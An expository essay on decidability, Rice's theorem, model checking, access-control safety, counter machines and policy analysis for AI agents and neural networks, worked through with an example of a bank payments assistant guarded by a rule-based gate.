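# What can be decided about finite rule systems and about learned models

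## Decidable, undecidable and confirmable properties

Computability theory studies which questions an algorithm can answer, given as much time and memory as it needs. It dates from the 1930s, and its best-known results show that for some precisely stated questions about programs, no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. These results bear on any attempt to guarantee what software will do, whether a person wrote it as a list of rules or a training process produced it as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numerical parameters. They are easy to overstate because they depend heavily on which systems a question covers, what inputs those systems can receive and how much memory they have.

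A bank might offer a payments assistant in which a language model (a neural network trained on text that produces text in reply) reads a customer's requests in ordinary language and proposes transfers. Three written rules apply: no recipient may get more than $500 in a day, every recipient must be on a list the customer has approved, and no transfer may go out after the customer revokes the assistant's access. If Ana is on the list and receives $300 in the morning, an afternoon transfer of $250 breaks the cap, but one of $200 does not. Checking a transfer against these rules requires each recipient's total for the day, the approved list, and a record of whether access has been revoked. Predicting whether the language model will ever propose a transfer that breaks the rules seems much harder, and computability theory gives exact terms for asking how much harder.

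### Decision problems and algorithms

A decision problem is a family, usually infinite, of yes-or-no questions of the same form. For example, "Is n prime?" is a decision problem, and "Is 91 prime?" is one member of it. The problem is decidable if a single algorithm (a fixed, finite procedure that a machine can follow) always stops with the right answer for every member. Primality is decidable because an algorithm can try every smaller number greater than 1 as a divisor and then stop. Whether a given day's log of transfers obeyed the three payment rules is also decidable, because an algorithm can go through the log, add up the totals and compare them with the rules.

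To prove that a problem is undecidable, one must rule out every possible algorithm, which requires a definition of "algorithm". Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, supplied one by describing a simple machine. It has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares. At each step, its condition and the symbol on the current square determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition comes next. Turing argued that these operations cover everything a person does when computing a number. Nobody can prove this claim, now known as the Church–Turing thesis, because it equates a formal definition with an informal idea. It is supported by the equivalence of Turing's machine to the rival definitions of computation, including ordinary programming languages such as C, which Fox (2024)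 points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*.

Turing also described a universal machine, which reads the description of any other machine from its tape and reproduces that machine's computation. Programs can therefore be inputs to other programs, so "does this program have property P?" becomes a decision problem like primality, with one question for each program.

Some undecidable properties can still be confirmed when they hold. A property is confirmable if some algorithm eventually outputs yes for every program that has it and never outputs yes for a program that lacks it, though the algorithm may run forever on programs that lack it. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) compares such an algorithm to a smoke alarm, because ringing is conclusive but silence doesn't rule out a fire. For example, we can confirm that a program prints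 the number 7 by running it until a 7 appears. While the program is still running and hasn't printed a 7, we can't conclude from the output so far that it never will.

If a property and its opposite are both confirmable, the property is decidable. An algorithm can alternate between steps of the two confirming procedures, and one of them must eventually succeed. So if a property is undecidable, at least one of the two, the property or its opposite, cannot be confirmed by any algorithm.

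### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide whether a program p eventually stops when run on an input x. Halting is confirmable, since one can run p on x and wait for it to stop, but it is undecidable. *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the standard proof of undecidability in a few lines.

Suppose some procedure H decides the halting problem, so that for any program and any input, H stops and correctly outputs "halts" or "does not halt". We can then use H to build a program q that takes the text of a program p as input. The program q calls H to find out whether p halts when given its own text, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "does not halt". When q runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs that it halts and stops if H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong either way. The argument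 assumes nothing about how H works except that it always stops with the right answer, so it rules out every such procedure. Because halting is confirmable but undecidable, running forever cannot also be confirmable.

Turing's 1936 paper contains neither this proof nor the halting problem, as Hamkins and Nenu show, although textbooks usually credit the proof to it. Turing's machines run forever by design, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no general process can determine which machines go on producing digits without end, and derived from this that none can determine whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument about stopping in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem. The printing problem and the halting problem can be translated into each other, but the printing problem is much closer in form to the bank's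 question about its payments assistant, which is whether it will ever send money to someone off the list.

### Rice's theorem

The program q is contrived, but many problems other than halting are also undecidable. This can be proved by reduction, a mechanical translation that turns each question of one problem into a question of another with the same answer. If the halting problem reduces to some problem B, then an algorithm for B would give an algorithm for halting. No algorithm for halting exists, so B is undecidable as well.

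Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, showed that nearly every question about what programs do is undecidable. A property is semantic if it depends only on a program's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem, in its usual modern form, is that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial semantic property for all programs.

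The proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Let P be the property, and let L be a program that loops forever on every input and does nothing else. Assume that L lacks P. (If L has it, run the argument on the property of lacking P; an algorithm that decides one decides the other.) Since P is non-trivial, some program G has it. Now take any machine M and any input w, and write a program T that works as follows:

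1. On input x, set x aside and run M on w, discarding whatever M produces.
2. If that run ever ends, run G on x and do whatever G does.

We can write T by pasting texts together, without running it. If M halts on w, T finishes step 1 on every input x and then behaves exactly like G. P depends only on behaviour, so T has P. If M never halts on w, T never leaves step 1, behaves exactly like L, and lacks P. We could therefore determine whether M halts on w by applying an algorithm that decides P to T. No algorithm can determine this for every M and w, so no algorithm decides P.

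For the payments case, let P be "sends money to someone off the list on at least one input". L sends nothing to anyone, so it lacks P. Let G be a program that sends $10 to a stranger whatever the customer types. T then first tries to solve a puzzle and pays the stranger only if the puzzle has a solution. Pérez-Acle uses the same construction with a program that opens a safe. "Behaviour" has to include the transfers a program makes as it runs, not only its final output. Step 1 has to run M as a simulation, cut off from the bank, so that nothing M does counts as a transfer by T.

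The proof uses each condition of the theorem. Non-triviality guarantees that G exists. Because P is semantic, T shares it with G when the two behave the same way, even though their texts are quite different. The third condition, which is easier to miss, is that the class of programs must contain T for every M and w, even when T runs forever. The class of all programs meets this condition, but a restricted class may not.

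*A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) works out what changes when every program in the class stops on every input. One such class is the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly those a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Another is the functions computable in polynomial time. For these classes, whether a program returns 5 on input 0 is a semantic, non-trivial property, and it is decidable because we can run the program on 0 and check the result.

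Hoyrup also found less obvious decidable properties. Suppose all the programs in the restricted language are numbered, and the complexity of a finite list of values is the lowest number of any program whose outputs begin with that list. Given a bound h(n) that never decreases and grows without limit, one such property is that, for every n, a function's first n values have complexity at most h(n). Given a program for the function, number i, the complexity of the function's opening values can never exceed i, so only the finitely many lengths n for which h(n) is below i need checking. Someone who could only feed the function inputs and watch the outputs, without seeing its program, could not, in general, even confirm the property.

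A property can still be undecidable when every program is guaranteed to stop. Rice's paper shows that properties of the set of values a function produces are just as undecidable for functions that are defined everywhere, and even for primitive recursive ones. For example, given M and w, we can write a program that on input n runs M on w for n steps and returns 1 if M has stopped by then and 0 otherwise. This program stops on every input, but deciding whether it ever returns 1 is the halting problem. So a guarantee of stopping lets us check any single input, but it is not by itself enough to check a claim about infinitely many inputs.

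Some finite sets of written rules can express any program, so Rice's theorem applies to them just as it does to software. Using the theorem to argue that AI systems cannot be proved aligned with human wishes is more contentious, and disputes over this argument repeatedly involve three distinctions.

### What the theorem leaves alone

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties. Fox defines a property as semantic if, whenever one machine has it, every other machine that computes the same function has it too. All other properties are syntactic. For example, many different machines compute the Fibonacci numbers, and any property that some of them have and others lack is syntactic. By this definition, the number of internal states, running time and memory use are all syntactic. Many syntactic properties are decidable, and some are as easy to check as counting a machine's states. Lecture slides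 from Harvey Mudd College give a subtler example, which is whether a machine ever uses more than 500 squares of tape on a given input. This is decidable because a machine confined to 500 squares has only finitely many arrangements of symbols, position and internal state. An algorithm can run the machine until it leaves the 500 squares, stops, or repeats an arrangement, in which case it will loop forever.

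A syntactic property can be undecidable. For example, whether a machine started on a blank tape ever enters state 12 is a syntactic question, because two machines with identical outputs can differ on it. Rice's theorem therefore does not apply, but a direct reduction from the halting problem shows that the question is undecidable. One can rewire any machine to enter state 12 exactly when it is about to stop, so an algorithm that answered the question would also solve the halting problem. If a trait of an AI system is not purely semantic, Rice's theorem cannot be used to prove it undecidable, but the trait may still be undecidable for other reasons.

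Undecidability is also a property of a whole class of systems, not of a single system. For one given program and one precisely stated property, the answer is either yes or no. A program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" must therefore be correct, though this doesn't tell us which. So the claim "this model's safety is undecidable" is, taken literally, confused. Rice noted in 1953 that special methods will exist for particular functions. Software engineers rely on such methods. For example, the automatic prover T2 has established that certain Windows device-driver routines always return.

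A single case can still be very hard. Pérez-Acle describes a short program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upward and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which Pérez-Acle describes as an open problem with no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. More generally, for any formal system that proves only true statements and whose proofs a computer can check, there are particular programs that never halt but that the system cannot prove never halt. Otherwise, one could decide the halting problem by running a program while searching through all the system's proofs. A stronger system may settle those programs, but it will leave others unsettled. Logicians also call a statement "undecidable" when a given system can neither prove nor refute it, which is a different sense of the word, though this argument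 connects the two.

The difference between an undecidable problem and a slow one, as Pérez-Acle puts it, concerns termination. More computing power cannot make an undecidable problem decidable, but a decidable problem may still need more computation than any possible computer could perform. A deterministic machine with m bits of memory, running without new input, has at most 2ᵐ distinct states, so if it has not stopped after 2ᵐ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. Halting is therefore decidable for every such machine. But for a machine with a million bits of memory, which is only 125 kilobytes, that limit is a number of steps with more than 300,000 digits. It is therefore strictly wrong to call the behaviour of a real computer with fixed memory undecidable, though it may well be true that nobody will ever compute the answer by this method.

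### Checkers that may return "don't know"

A program checker takes a program and a specification, which is a formal statement of the required behaviour. The checker is sound if it never approves a program that violates the specification, and complete if it approves every program that meets it. A checker can trivially be sound by approving nothing, or complete by approving everything. A checker that is both sound and complete and always stops decides whether a program meets the specification. Rice's theorem therefore rules out this combination for any non-trivial semantic property over the class of all programs, and most checking tools do not attempt it.

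A checker can avoid this obstacle if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Suppose somebody has proved the correctness of a payment routine that adds each proposed amount to the recipient's total for the day, refuses the transfer if the result is above $500, and records it otherwise. A checker for the daily cap could approve a program if its text shows that every transfer goes through this routine and that no other part of the program can alter the recorded totals. Otherwise, the checker would run the program for a limited time on a few thousand sample inputs, reject it if a violation occurred, and answer "don't know" if none did. This checker always stops and is sound, but it is not complete. For example, it would answer "don't know" for a program that respects the cap by sending a single dollar to a single person each day without using the routine.

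Refining a checker cannot remove all such gaps. If a sound checker that always stops missed only finitely many compliant programs, adding them as a table of exceptions would make it complete as well. No checker that always stops is both sound and complete, so the original must miss infinitely many. How much this matters depends on who writes the programs. A bank that commissions its own software can require every transfer to go through the approved routine, and then the programs the checker cannot judge are mostly ones the bank never wanted. The type systems of many programming languages make the same trade-off. The compiler rejects some programs that would have run without fault, and programmers learn to write the kind it accepts. The trade-off is worse for systems that nobody designed to be checked, which often include trained neural networks.

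### Three senses of "open input space"

People often contrast rules with learned models by saying that rules handle a closed set of inputs and models handle an open one. "Open" can mean at least three things here, and what an algorithm can determine depends on which is meant.

The daily cap compares a total with $500 but doesn't limit the amount someone might request, so there are infinitely many possible requests. An analyst can still cover every amount with two cases, totals up to $500 and totals above it. An infinite set of inputs is therefore not enough to make a question undecidable. The operations a program can perform on the numbers matter more. A program that can store numbers of any size and keep computing with them has, in effect, unlimited memory.

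It can mean text of unlimited length. A conversation with the payments assistant, for example, might have no maximum. Again, length alone doesn't determine whether questions about a program are decidable. A program that scans the text for the word "revoke" needs the same few bits of memory however long the text is, so questions about what it will do remain decidable. They can be undecidable for a program that keeps the whole text available and computes with it, because its working memory grows with its input. The step-counting program described earlier is an example if n is the number of characters in the message. It answers every message, but determining whether some message will make it return 1 is the halting problem.

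An assistant that makes payments may also have to act in a world that nobody has modelled. A customer with two sisters may write "pay my sister back", someone who has stolen the phone may type an ordinary request, or an account on the approved list may now belong to a different person. We would like to know whether the assistant acts as the customer would want in all such situations, but nobody has specified the situations or the right response in each. Without that specification there is no decision problem, so the question is neither decidable nor undecidable. Faster computers and theorems like Rice's become relevant only once someone writes a specification, and a proof then covers only what the specification mentions. For example, a proof that money goes only to accounts on the list can be correct even if the account listed under Ana's name belongs to somebody else.

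## Finite rule systems and where their questions stop being decidable

The three payment rules are precise enough to serve as a specification, but a customer can request infinitely many different transfers, in sequences of any length, so no algorithm can try them all. In many rule systems, though, the rules depend on only a few facts about each request. They therefore divide all possible requests into finitely many classes and treat every request in a class the same way, so an algorithm only has to check one case from each class.

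### Truth tables and satisfiability

Three yes-or-no facts determine whether the rules allow a single transfer: whether the recipient is on the list, whether the transfer would bring the recipient's total for the day above $500, and whether the customer has revoked access. These facts can combine in eight ways, so a truth table with eight rows covers every possible transfer. Only one row allows the transfer. If someone rewrites the rules using the same three facts, comparing the two tables row by row shows whether the new version ever gives a different answer.

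A truth table for rules that depend on 30 facts has more than a billion rows, and each further fact doubles the number. The general problem, called satisfiability, is to decide whether any row makes a given formula true. The formula joins yes-or-no facts with "and", "or" and "not". Satisfiability is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that checking a proposed row is quick, nobody knows a method that always finds a suitable row quickly, and such a method would also give fast solutions to many other hard problems. Satisfiability is still decidable, and solvers handle many practical formulas whose full tables would be too large to write down.

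Some rows may describe things that cannot happen. Suppose one rule depends on whether the amount is above $500 and another on whether the new total is above $500. No transfer has an amount above $500 and a new total of $500 or less, so an analyser has to discard that row, or it will report problems that no customer could cause. An algorithm can always work out which rows can occur if the rules only add and compare whole numbers, but no algorithm can do so in general if the rules can also multiply whole numbers of unlimited size together. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether any whole numbers satisfy it. A rule that blocks a request if its numbers satisfy a particular equation takes only a few multiplications to apply, but no algorithm can determine in general whether such a rule will ever block anything.

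### Reachability and model checking

The cap and the revocation rule depend on earlier events, so we can't tell from a table of single transfers what can happen over a day. The standard model of rules with a limited memory is the finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and has a table giving the next state for each state and input. The revocation rule needs only two states, "active" and "revoked".

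An algorithm can determine whether an automaton can ever reach a bad state by listing all the states it can reach. The list starts with the initial state. Each round adds every state that a single input can lead to from a state already on the list, and the algorithm stops when a round adds nothing new. With N states, this takes at most N rounds. The answer holds for input sequences of every length, because any sequence of N or more steps visits some state twice, and removing the steps between those visits gives a shorter sequence that ends in the same state.

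Reachability is enough for requirements that something bad never happens, but not for a requirement such as "every request eventually gets an answer", which concerns runs that may go on forever. Model checking handles both. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France developed it in the early 1980s. *Model Checking* (Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, 2009) describes a method that takes an abstract model of hardware or software and a specification in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The method determines whether the model satisfies the specification and, if not, produces an execution that violates it. For a request that never gets an answer, that execution might be a path to the request followed by a loop of states that contains no answer. *Complexity Results for Model Checking*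 (Cheng, 1995) uses the fact that if a finite system has an infinite run that satisfies a formula, it also has one made of a path and a repeating loop, both of bounded length. Because of that bound, the search for such a run can be finite.

How hard model checking is depends on the logic and on how the system is described. When the input lists every state, model checking takes polynomial time for CTL, a logic for statements about which states can follow which. Deciding whether some run satisfies a formula is NP-complete if "eventually" is the only temporal operator, and PSPACE-complete for a fuller logic of runs. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It includes every problem in NP, and the PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in it. According to lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, the time to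 check a formula of the fuller logic is exponential in the length of the formula but only proportional to the size of the system. Specifications tend to be short, so checking them is often easier than the PSPACE result suggests.

Systems, however, tend to be large. People usually describe them with a program or a set of rules instead of listing their states, and a description with 40 on-off flags can have about a trillion states. Cheng shows that model checking for such compact descriptions stays within PSPACE for all three logics, since an algorithm can generate states as needed and keep only a few in memory. The running time can still be exponential. This is the state-explosion problem, and much of the work on model checking tries to avoid it.

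### One recipient and 1,004 states

Suppose the bank puts a gate between the assistant and the payment system, a small rule-based program that allows or blocks each transfer before it takes effect. The gate stores a running total for each recipient and each day. When the language model proposes a transfer of v dollars, the gate checks that the customer has not revoked access and that the total plus v is at most 500. If both conditions hold, it allows the transfer and adds v to the total. We want to know whether any recipient can get more than $500 in a day. Nobody can predict what the model will propose, so the analysis must cover every possible proposal. We assume that amounts are whole dollars to keep the numbers small, and we ignore the approved list because it can only block more transfers.

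The number of recipients is unlimited, so the gate could have to store any number of totals. But its decision about a transfer to Ana today depends only on her total for today and the revocation record. If somebody gets more than $500 in a day in some history, we can delete every transfer to anybody else or on any other day. The gate would treat the remaining transfers the same way, so the breach would still occur. Therefore, if a breach is possible at all, it is possible with one recipient on one day, and we need to examine only that case.

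The running total could also be any whole number if the gate has a fault. But nothing subtracts from it, so once it is above 500 it stays above 500, and the gate makes the same decisions whether it is 501 or 9,000. We can therefore replace all totals above 500 with a single value, "over", which leaves 502 possible values (0 to 500, and "over"). Access is either active or revoked, so there are 2 × 502 = 1,004 states. Proposed amounts fall into 502 classes in the same way, one for each amount from 0 to 500 and one for everything larger. With the customer's command to revoke access, each state has 503 possible inputs, so the whole table has about half a million entries.

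The search starts with a total of 0 and access active. One transfer can bring the total to any value up to 500, and the customer can revoke access at any of these totals. From a total of 300, a proposal of $200 leads to 500, but the gate blocks a proposal of $250 and the state doesn't change. After revocation, the gate blocks everything. The search reaches 1,002 states and then finds nothing new. It never reaches the two states where the total is "over". So no sequence of proposals, of any length and to any number of recipients, can send more than $500 to one recipient in a day.

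Now suppose a programmer made the gate compare v alone, rather than the total plus v, with 500. The search would reach "over" after two transfers, such as $300 and then $250, and output them as a counterexample. Counting in cents instead of dollars would raise the number of states to 100,004, which a computer could still search easily.

### Rules that build their own memory

These methods work because the system is finite-state, meaning it has only finitely many possible states. A finite set of rules doesn't guarantee this. A Turing machine follows a finite table of rules, but its tape gives it unlimited memory, and the halting problem for Turing machines is undecidable.

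Rules that seem to have nothing to do with computation can provide a tape too. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models how operating systems control access to files. It uses a matrix with a row for each subject (typically a running process) and a column for each object (a file or another subject), and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. A finite set of commands can change the matrix. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a fixed sequence of operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or object. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it. Commands contain no loops and no arithmetic. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given matrix, can put a particular right into a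 cell that didn't already contain it. If none can, the paper calls the matrix safe for that right.

Harrison and colleagues proved that safety is undecidable by simulating a Turing machine in the matrix. Each tape square is a subject, and each subject owns the next, which records the order of the squares. If a square holds the symbol X, its subject has a right called X over itself. The machine's state is another such right, held by the subject at the machine's current position. For each transition in the machine's table, a command checks for the required state and symbol, deletes them, and enters the new ones in the appropriate cells. If the machine moves beyond the last square, a command creates another subject. The right that represents the final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state, so an algorithm for safety would also decide whether any Turing machine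 reaches its final state, which no algorithm can do. They also noted that safety is undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, if those commands simulate a universal Turing machine and the starting matrix can vary.

The undecidability proof depends on the ability to create subjects. Without it, the matrix never grows, so it can be filled in only finitely many ways, and safety becomes decidable, although PSPACE-complete. Any real computer limits the number of objects, so safety is also decidable there, strictly speaking, but the limit does not make it easy to decide.

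Two other restrictions are of limited use. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for deciding safety in systems where every command performs a single operation, but conceded that such systems are not very realistic. Even creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects a faulty assumption in Harrison and colleagues' argument that this case belongs to NP. Safety is undecidable even for monotonic systems, which cannot delete anything, because they can simulate a Turing machine by copying its whole tape at each step instead of erasing symbols. Purdue University's lecture notes, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, cite a 1978 paper by Harrison and Ruzzo for this result.

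Some protection systems can still be analysed. In the same year, 1976, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented one whose security can be decided in time proportional to the system's size, according to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter.

### Two counters are enough

Marvin Minsky showed that a rule system can be undecidable with only two counters instead of a tape. A two-counter machine stores two whole numbers, with no upper limit on either, and follows a finite list of instructions. Each instruction either adds one to a counter or tests whether a counter is zero and subtracts one if it isn't. The result of the test determines which instruction comes next.

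To simulate a Turing machine with counters, we first split its tape at the machine's current position and read each half as a binary number, with the digit nearest the split last. Moving along the tape then amounts to doubling one number and halving the other, which a machine with a few spare counters can do by repeated addition and subtraction. Four counters are enough for this. The last step is to replace the four counters with two.

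Lipton (2009), in *Minsky Did Theory*, explains Minsky's trick. If the four counters hold a, b, c and d, the machine stores the number 2ᵃ3ᵇ5ᶜ7ᵈ in one counter and uses the other for working. For example, the values 3, 1, 0 and 2 become 8 × 3 × 1 × 49 = 1,176. To test whether c is zero, the machine moves this number one unit at a time into the working counter, using its instructions to track the remainder on division by 5. The remainder is 1, so 1,176 is not a multiple of 5 and c must be zero. To add one to c, the machine repeatedly subtracts one from the full counter and adds five to the working counter until the full one is empty. The working counter then holds 5,880, which represents 3, 1, 1 and 2.

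A machine that encodes long lists of numbers with primes is so slow that it would do nothing useful in the lifetime of the universe, according to a lecture note from the University of Edinburgh's *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, which writes out the instructions in full. The proof doesn't depend on speed, though. Any algorithm that could decide whether two-counter machines halt would also solve the halting problem for Turing machines. Lipton adds that one counter is not enough, because an algorithm can decide whether a one-counter machine ever reaches a given instruction.

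### Caps, quotas and revocation

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses two-counter machines to find where it becomes impossible to analyze the policies that govern AI agents (language models that can send email, move money or call other software). A policy here is a set of rules that forbids certain sequences of actions. One of the most basic checks is whether a policy forbids anything, since one that can never take effect is probably a mistake.

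Ray proved that this is undecidable if policies can use two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. The proof turns a two-counter machine into a policy. Each time the agent performs an action called "tick", the policy's counters change as the machine's next instruction requires, and if the machine reaches its halting instruction, the policy forbids the action that led there. Another action, "safe", ends the simulation and permits everything from then on, so the policy always allows something. The policy forbids some sequence of actions exactly when the machine halts. Enforcing the policy is still easy, because each action takes only one instruction to process, even though no algorithm can determine in advance which such policies will ever block anything.

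The same question is decidable, and in PSPACE, for a more restricted class of policies. This class includes spending caps for each recipient, quotas, limits on the number of actions in a given period, bans on sending anything after revocation, and requirements to log in before getting access. Two of its restrictions also hold in the 1,004-state example. Counters can only go up, and each test compares one counter, possibly together with the amount in the current action, to a fixed number. All counter values above the largest number in the tests can then be treated as one value, as totals above $500 were.

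A rule applied to each recipient separately can read only that recipient's record, so one recipient can stand for all of them. This is the main difference from the access matrix, in which a command can test how one subject is related to another and so link subjects into a tape. Ray's policies can also involve unlimited numbers of recipients, but the recipients' records never interact.

Finally, no rule can read another rule's records, and the policy forbids an action if any rule forbids it, so an analyser can check the rules one at a time. For the payments policy, it would check 502 states for the cap and two for revocation, instead of 1,004 combinations. The saving is small with two rules but enormous with thirty, because the numbers of states are added instead of multiplied. They still multiply within a rule that tracks several quantities together. For example, ten quotas of 500 in one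 rule give about 10²⁷ combinations. Because the problem is in PSPACE, an algorithm can search these with little memory, but it may take far too long.

A policy can easily leave this class by accident. The rule "never send out more than has come in" is enough, because it compares one counter with another, even though both totals only ever go up. The difference between the totals rises when money comes in and falls when money goes out, and testing whether the totals are equal tests whether the difference is zero. Two such pairs of totals can therefore simulate a two-counter machine, and Ray points out that comparisons between counters can restore the power that the ban on subtraction removed. One such rule does not make a policy impossible to analyse, but Ray's theorem no longer covers that policy.

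Refunds that reduce a recipient's total also fall outside the class. So does a cap on any rolling 24-hour period, because old transfers would have to be subtracted from the total. A cap for each calendar day avoids subtraction because each day starts a new record. Something outside the policy must label each transfer with the correct day, and Ray's result assumes that a trusted clock does this.

### Cedar

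Some designers of policy languages have accepted restrictions like these to make analysis possible. Cedar, for example, is a language for rules about who may do what to which resource and under what conditions. Amazon Web Services created it and uses it in its own products. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) describe its design in *Cedar*. Each policy either permits or forbids a class of requests, and Cedar allows a request only if at least one policy permits it and none forbids it. Policies have no general loops and cannot change data, so every evaluation ends, and the order of the policies makes no difference.

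A compiler translates policies into a formula so that an SMT solver can analyse them. An SMT solver is a program that looks for values that make a formula true, and the formula can mention numbers, text and sets as well as yes-or-no facts. Developers can use this to check whether a rewritten set of policies is equivalent to the original. The formula then describes a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If the solver finds such a request, the developer gets it as a counterexample. If none exists, the two sets agree on every possible request, for all possible data about users and resources. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, any user of a to-do list application may create lists and see their own, except that interns may not create them. A developer replaces these policies with a single one, and the solver finds an intern who could see their own lists before but can't any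 more.

User groups were the hardest part to encode. A team can be part of another team, but no team can contain itself, even indirectly. If the formula leaves out this condition, the solver reports false alarms in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. If the formula states the condition for all teams with the quantifier "for all", the encoding becomes undecidable and the solver may time out or fail to give an answer. Any given policy refers to only finitely many users, teams and resources, even though the data could contain any number of them, so the designers stated the condition only for those, which is enough. The resulting analysis is decidable, and the designers proved on paper that it is sound and complete. In their tests on three example applications, encoding and solving took 75 milliseconds on average.

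In return, Cedar's users can search only for membership in sets and groups. Rego, a popular alternative based on the logic language Datalog, lets users write recursive rules that define their own searches through data. But whether two Datalog programs are equivalent is undecidable, so Rego cannot have a complete equivalence checker like Cedar's.

Cedar could express only part of the payments policy. It stores nothing between requests, so the bank's software would have to add up the day's transfers and supply the total with each request. Cedar's analysis could then show that the policies never allow a transfer that would bring the supplied total above $500. Checking that the supplied total is always right would take a state search like the one above, applied to the bank's software, because the total depends on the sequence of transfers.

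### Rules that don't match what their authors meant

The search through 1,004 states proved that no recipient gets more than $500 in a day. The bank presumably adopted the cap to limit how much a thief or a confused assistant could send to one person. Someone could still receive $500 at 11:59 p.m. and another $500 two minutes later, because the rule counts by calendar day. A person with two accounts on the approved list could receive $1,000 on the same day. The search does not report either case because neither violates the property it checks.

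The search also assumed that the gate handles one proposal at a time. If two copies of the gate run at once, each could read a total of $300 and allow a transfer of $200, and the recipient would end up with $700. The proof is correct for the model, but the model leaves out this possibility. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Sifakis named building faithful models and state explosion as the two basic problems of model checking. He said that building faithful models is fairly easy for hardware and harder for software, and that nobody knows how to do it for systems made of software running on hardware.

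Authors can also misunderstand the language they are writing in. Suppose a Cedar policy forbids transfers to accounts marked as suspicious, but some accounts lack the field that holds this mark, so evaluating the policy for them causes an error. Cedar ignores a policy that produces an error, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains, so the transfer goes through if another policy permits it, although the author might have expected the error to block it. Cedar has a separate validator that catches most mistakes of this kind, if developers use it. An equivalence check might not help, since two versions of a policy can contain the same mistake.

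The property may also need adjusting before it expresses what people care about. Under Harrison and colleagues' definition, an owner who deliberately shares a file has leaked a right, so almost every useful system is unsafe. They recommended removing the owner and any other trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether the system is safe. That gives a more useful answer, but someone has to decide whom to trust, and the algorithm cannot check that decision.

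Decidability does make such mistakes easier to find, because asking another question takes little work and a non-specialist can judge a concrete counterexample. The bank could ask whether one person can receive $1,000 within an hour, and the answer would reveal both the midnight problem and the second account. But someone has to think of that question, and the 1,004-state model cannot express it until someone adds the time of day and a record of which accounts belong to the same person.

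## Neural networks with inputs of fixed size

The bank could also train a small neural network to estimate how likely a proposed transfer is to be fraudulent. The network would take the same few numerical details of each transfer, such as the amount, the time of day and the age of the recipient's account, and return a score. Training adjusts its parameters until its scores fit past cases, without anyone writing rules. A person reading the parameters will usually learn very little, but for many networks an algorithm can use them to answer a precise question about every possible input.

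This is possible because the network performs a fixed number of operations on a fixed number of values, so it always stops and cannot store a growing record. The values can be arbitrarily large.

### A network with two units

A neural network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant together, and applies an activation function to the total. One very common activation function is ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

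f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

We want to prove that f(x) ≤ 1 for every real number x. Testing can't cover every value, but the first unit changes its behaviour only at 0 and the second only at 1, which leaves three cases:

- If x is below 0, both units output 0, so f(x) = 0.
- If x is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x is above 1, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs x − 1, so f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1.

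That completes the proof. It makes no difference whether a person chose the weights or training produced them.

The same method works for any ReLU network. A unit is "on" if its total is positive and "off" otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, every unit's output is a linear function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, and the conditions that produce this pattern of on and off units are linear inequalities. If the requirement is linear too, such as "if the amount is above $10,000 and the account is less than a day old, the score is at least 0.9", a violation that uses this pattern is a solution to a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can, in polynomial time, find a solution to such a list or show that there isn't one, even if the inputs have no upper limit. A network has finitely many units and so finitely many patterns, and an algorithm can check them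 all. Whether a ReLU network meets a linear requirement is therefore decidable.

### Bounding and branching

Two units have four patterns of on and off, but one never occurs here because the first unit can't be off while the second is on. With 300 units there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. No computer could check them one at a time, so solvers try to rule out many at once by calculating bounds.

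When x is between −2 and 3 in the earlier two-unit network, the first unit's output is between 0 and 3 and the second's is between 0 and 2, so f(x) is at most 3. This bound is too weak to prove that f(x) is at most 1, because it doesn't take into account that both units receive the same x. Straight lines give a better bound. Over this range, ReLU(x) is never above the line 0.6(x + 2), and ReLU(x − 1) is never below the line 0.6(x − 1). Subtracting the second line from the first shows that f(x) is at most 1.8. The second line could have any slope from 0 to 1, but 0.6 gives the lowest bound.

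A bound of 1.8 is still too high, so the solver branches on the second unit. If that unit is off, x is at most 1, so the first unit outputs at most 1 and the proof is complete for this branch. If it is on, x is above 1, so the first unit must be on too and f(x) is exactly 1, which completes the proof without branching on the first unit.

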